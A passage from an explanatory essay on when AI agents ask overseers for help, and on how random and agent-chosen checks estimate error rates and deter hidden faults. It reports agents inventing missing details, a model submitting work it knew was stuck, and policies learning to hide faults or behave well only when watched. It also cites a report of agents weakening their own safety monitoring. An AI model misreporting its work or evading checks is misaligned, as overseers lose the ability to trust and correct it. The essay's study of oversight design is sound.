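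*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) tests an agent that updates a belief as evidence arrives and asks for help when the belief crosses a threshold. This rule had a lower total cost than a carefully tuned fixed rule in all three settings, though the advantage was small when the agent's assumptions were wrong (0.158 compared with 0.166). *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) trains the rule for requesting expert input together with the model that uses the input, and caps the share of cases the expert sees.

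A well-chosen question can also help with later cases. *SynAct* (2026) directs a fixed budget of expert attention to the decisions that appear most consequential. The expert turns each lesson into a rule that the agent applies when the same kind of failure recurs.

### When training discourages questions

All this assumes that the agent benefits from having its errors found. It does in the formal problem, because unobserved rewards still count towards its return. But in training a real policy, the algorithm can use only observed rewards.

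If the training algorithm records a reward of 0 for every unqueried action, the policy learns to query its good actions and not its bad ones, as the agent that moved between three places did in the earlier example.

Leaving unqueried actions out of the training data doesn't solve the problem. If a bad action has a reward of −1 and a query costs 0.2, taking the action with a query gives a total of −1.2. Training on that total makes the policy less likely to take the action with a query, but shifts some of the probability to taking the same action without one. This adds to the effect of the query cost, which by itself teaches temporal-difference learners to stop querying.

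Designers can respond by rewarding the questions themselves. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses one reward for deciding when to ask and another for how well each question recovers the missing fact. *When and What to Ask* (2026) rewards targeted questions and penalises premature answers. Trinh and colleagues add 0.3 for each relevant question and subtract 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, so a question is worth asking if its chance of being relevant is above one in four. They also reward the model at the end for the share of gaps it found.

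With this training, a model with 32 billion parameters found more of the gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. But Trinh and colleagues had a list of the gaps in every task, so they knew which questions to reward. An overseer in normal use has no such list, and rewarding every question equally would encourage the agent to ask easy ones.

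### Errors the agent doesn't suspect

An agent that aims to have its errors found still won't ask about an action it wrongly believes is right. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies systems that can give each answer a score using few resources or use more resources to check it reliably. It proves that if the scores are calibrated, so that 90% of answers with a score of 0.9 are right, the best policy is to accept high-scoring answers, reject low-scoring ones and use the reliable check on the rest.

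Suppose such a system accepts 900 answers with a score of 0.99. If the scores are calibrated, about nine are wrong. If only 90% of the answers are right, 90 are wrong, but the extra errors go unnoticed because nobody checks the answers the system accepts. The paper also develops a method that doesn't rely on calibration. Any such method must check some confident answers to find out how often they are wrong.

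Confident errors were common in the tests by Trinh and colleagues. An agent had to resolve every gap to complete a task, and a task counts as completed in the table if at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Gaps found" is the share of gaps the agent asked about, and "relevant questions" is the share of its questions that were about a real gap.

| Model and task | Completed with all details | Completed when it had to ask | Gaps found | Relevant questions |
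|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
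| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of one category of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues blame training that rewards completed tasks and pleasing answers but doesn't penalise a model for confidently solving the wrong problem. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions.

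*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes similar results from earlier tests, in which ten language models asked for clarification too rarely, especially later in a conversation, and agents using software tools tended to invent missing details. Training can also help. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a trained module with eight billion parameters matched GPT-5 on programming tasks while asking 41% fewer questions.

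An agent's requests are useful only if they do better than random requests made equally often. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) let three older models decide when to get help, such as further test results for a diagnosis or a hint from a stronger model on a mathematics problem. The table shows the percentage of cases in which help would have improved the answer but the model didn't ask for it, out of all cases in which help would have improved the answer. The percentage that random requests at the same rate would miss is in brackets.

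| Task | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 71 (77) | 53 (53) | 28 (46) |
| Questions about data tables | 11 (24) | 43 (54) | 63 (70) |
| Household planning | 58 (58) | 34 (37) | 46 (51) |
| Mathematics | 71 (72) | 14 (35) | 37 (47) |

In three of the twelve combinations, the model's choices beat random choices by at most a fifth of a percentage point. Gemini did no better than random on medical diagnosis but much better on mathematics, so an overseer can't assume that an agent that asks well in one task will ask well in another.

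### Measuring how often the agent is wrong

Checks that the agent chooses are a poor guide to its overall error rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes are bad. The agent picks 100 episodes for checking, and two are bad. An overseer who treats the checked episodes as typical will estimate an error rate of 2%. The other 98 bad episodes are among the 900 that nobody checked, where the error rate is almost 11%.

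If the overseer picks 100 episodes at random instead, about ten will be bad. The estimate is then 10% on average, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points. The overseer can be fairly sure that the true rate is between about 4% and 16%.

More checks don't correct the bias in the agent's choices. If the agent picks 400 episodes and 2% of them are bad, the standard error of that rate falls to 0.7 percentage points, so the overseer becomes more confident in a biased estimate. Importance weighting can correct for uneven selection, but only if every episode had a known, nonzero chance of being picked.

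The bias can also go the other way. An agent that asks about the episodes it doubts might pick 100 and find that 40 are bad, which makes its rate of bad episodes look four times as high as it is. These checks are still useful because they let the overseer fix 40 bad episodes, instead of the ten or so in a random sample of 100. An overseer who penalised the agent for the high rate would be penalising it for choosing useful checks.

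Random checks are bad at finding rare faults. If one episode in 1,000 is dangerous, 100 random checks have less than a 10% chance of including a dangerous one. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 checks. If the agent can recognise even some of the dangerous episodes, the overseer can find those with far fewer checks by following the agent's requests.

### Deterring hidden faults

An agent that gains from a fault has no reason to request a check that would expose it. Random checks can remove the gain. Suppose hiding a fault is worth 1 to the agent, while detection forfeits this gain and costs the agent another 19. If the overseer checks a fraction p of cases and every check reveals any fault, the expected gain from a hidden fault is

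(1 − p) × 1 − p × 19 = 1 − 20p.

This is zero at p = 5%, so checking 5% of cases removes the incentive. This low rate is enough because the penalty is large. If a detected agent lost only 1 beyond the gain itself, the overseer would have to check half of all cases. With the original penalty, if the overseer found only half of the faults in the cases it checked, it would have to check 10% of cases instead of 5%. The agent also mustn't be able to predict which cases the overseer will check.

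The same calculation shows how to treat faults that the agent reports itself. If the agent loses only the gain when it reports a fault, reporting is worth 0 and is better than hiding the fault whenever the overseer checks more than 5% of cases. If it also receives the penalty of 19, reporting is worth −19, and hiding is at least as good however often the overseer checks. Harsh penalties for faults found in requested checks would therefore stop the agent from requesting checks on its faults.

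The calculation may not hold for a learned policy, which responds to what happened in training rather than working out the odds. Suppose training rewards the fault because it lets the agent pass an automatic test, and the agent commits the fault ten times. With a 5% checking rate, there is a 60% chance that the overseer finds none of the ten, in which case training rewards the fault every time and never penalises it.

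The training method can also shrink the penalty. Some designers keep training stable by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. The penalty of 19 then counts as only 1, so the overseer has to check half of all cases instead of 5%. After training, penalties have no effect on the policy unless somebody trains it again. Penalties also can't deter mistakes that the agent doesn't know it is making.

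A policy might also learn to recognise when people check its work, and behave well only then. The overseer can make this harder by choosing what to check only after the agent has finished the work. Agents may also interfere with the checks. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring.

### Audits that depend on what the agent reports

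Economists have studied a related problem, costly state verification, since the 1970s. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considers people whose resources others can't see unless somebody pays to verify them. He offers this as one explanation for why many loans are simple debts with a fixed repayment.

For example, suppose a firm owes £60 and earns either £100 or £40. If the lender always believed the firm, the firm would always report £40. Under a simple debt, a firm that pays the full £60 doesn't have to prove anything, because the lender doesn't need to know its income. If the firm says it can't pay, which is what a dishonest firm would want to say, the lender pays for an audit. The firm's report therefore determines whether the lender audits.

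An AI agent is usually most tempted to report falsely that its work is finished and has no problems. A system that checks only the cases the agent doubts can miss these reports, because the agent can avoid a check by claiming to be confident. Overseers should therefore also check some of the reports that would benefit the agent if they were false.

They needn't check all of them. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) includes a case in which a principal decides how much of a public good to provide after hearing people's reports. If a report t leads to an amount d(t), and d_min is the least that any report leads to, the best probability of an audit is

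a(t) = 1 − d_min/d(t).

A liar who reports t keeps d(t) only if there is no audit, so the lie is worth (1 − a(t)) × d(t) on average. The formula makes this equal to d_min, so lying gains nothing. If d_min is 20, the principal should audit a report worth 25 20% of the time and a report worth 50 60% of the time. In the paper's main model, where the decision is yes or no, the best audit rule is not random.

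When these rules work, everyone the principal audits turns out to be honest, because the audits make honesty worthwhile. An overseer who sees only honest results might mistakenly conclude that the audits waste money and stop them.

An overseer may also have too few reviewers to audit every suspicious report. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a principal who divides a good among n agents but can audit only k of them. Every agent wants as much of the good as possible. The best scheme combines random audits, targeted using the agents' reports, with changes to how much they receive. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025) has the agent make a payment before any audit. The principal can collect more than this payment only if it audits, and then it can collect up to the agent's whole income.

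In many settings, the best auditing scheme also rewards people whose audited reports prove true. A bonus for passing a check could help with AI agents too, since it would partly offset training's tendency to discourage questions. But the economic results depend on people understanding the audit rules and responding to them in their own interest. That assumption is as doubtful for a learned policy here as it is in the simple deterrence calculation.

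### Combining random checks with requests

Theoretical work on asking for help uses both checks chosen by the agent and checks chosen by the overseer. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that can make mistakes it can't undo, but can ask a mentor to show it what to do before it acts. They prove that, in general, an agent that queries less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides possible situations into many small groups, each with its own safe action, so that a query in one group reveals nothing about the others. If there are far more groups than queries, the agent must guess in most of them.

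The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. In the algorithm, the agent queries the mentor at random in a small share of rounds and uses the answers to improve its policy, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks whenever the mentor has not approved its planned action in a sufficiently similar situation, which limits the harm from each mistake.

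*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to tasks with many steps. The agent's reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls to zero. But the bound on the number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 queries over a million rounds for one dimension and 530,000 for ten, so an agent in a complicated environment may need help for a very long time.

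Both algorithms assume the agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. Kiyani and colleagues avoid this assumption. For each case, their system estimates the chance that help would improve the answer. It always asks for help if this estimate reaches a threshold, λ, and otherwise asks with a small probability, μ. If 20% of cases reach the threshold and μ is 0.1, the system asks in 28% of cases.

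The system uses the random requests to check whether its threshold, λ, is in the right place. The designer chooses α, the acceptable share of useful help that the system misses. When a request below the threshold turns out to be useful, the system lowers λ by η(1 − μ − α)/μ, where η is the step size. When a request above the threshold is useful, the system raises λ by ηα. With μ = 0.1, α = 0.2 and η = 0.01, λ falls by 0.07 in the first case and rises by 0.002 in the second. The decrease is larger partly because each random request represents about ten similar cases.

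Kiyani and colleagues prove that the share of useful help missed stays close to α in the long run, even if the scores are bad. Bad scores lead to more requests instead. But the guarantee tightens slowly. With these settings and 95% confidence, it allows the share to exceed α by more than 70 percentage points after 1,000 cases where help would have been useful, and by 6 to 7 points after 100,000.

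In their experiments, the share settled near its target much sooner. They set α to the share each model had missed when it made its own decisions. Scores learned from the text of each case then led to fewer requests than the model's own decisions in all twelve combinations of model and task. Using the model's stated confidence as the score was less reliable and sometimes led to more requests. A larger μ kept the error closer to its target but used more help.

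### Dividing the budget

An overseer with a fixed number of checks has to split them between random selection and the agent's requests. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 episodes are bad and the overseer can check 100. Of the episodes the agent requests, 40% are bad, compared with 10% of all episodes. The table ignores the small overlap between random and requested checks.

| Random checks | Requested checks | Bad episodes found | Standard error of the estimated error rate |
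|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | No reliable estimate |
| 25 | 75 | 32.5 | 6 points |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 3 points |

The overseer can work out how many random checks it needs for measurement and deterrence, then let the agent choose the rest. In the deterrence example, 5% of 1,000 episodes is 50 random checks, which leaves half of the budget for the agent's requests. If hidden faults aren't a concern and a rough estimate is enough, 25 random checks may do.

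The overseer should reserve time for random checks. If requests and random checks share one queue, an agent can fill it with easy cases and leave no time for other cases. Requesting a check on one episode shouldn't lower the chance of a random check on another.

The random checks also show whether the agent should keep its share of the checking budget. If 40% of requested checks find a bad episode and 10% of random checks do, one requested check finds as many errors, on average, as four random ones. If only 2% of requested checks find one, as in the earlier example, a random check is five times as likely to find an error, and the overseer should move most of the budget to random checks until the agent gets better at choosing what to check.
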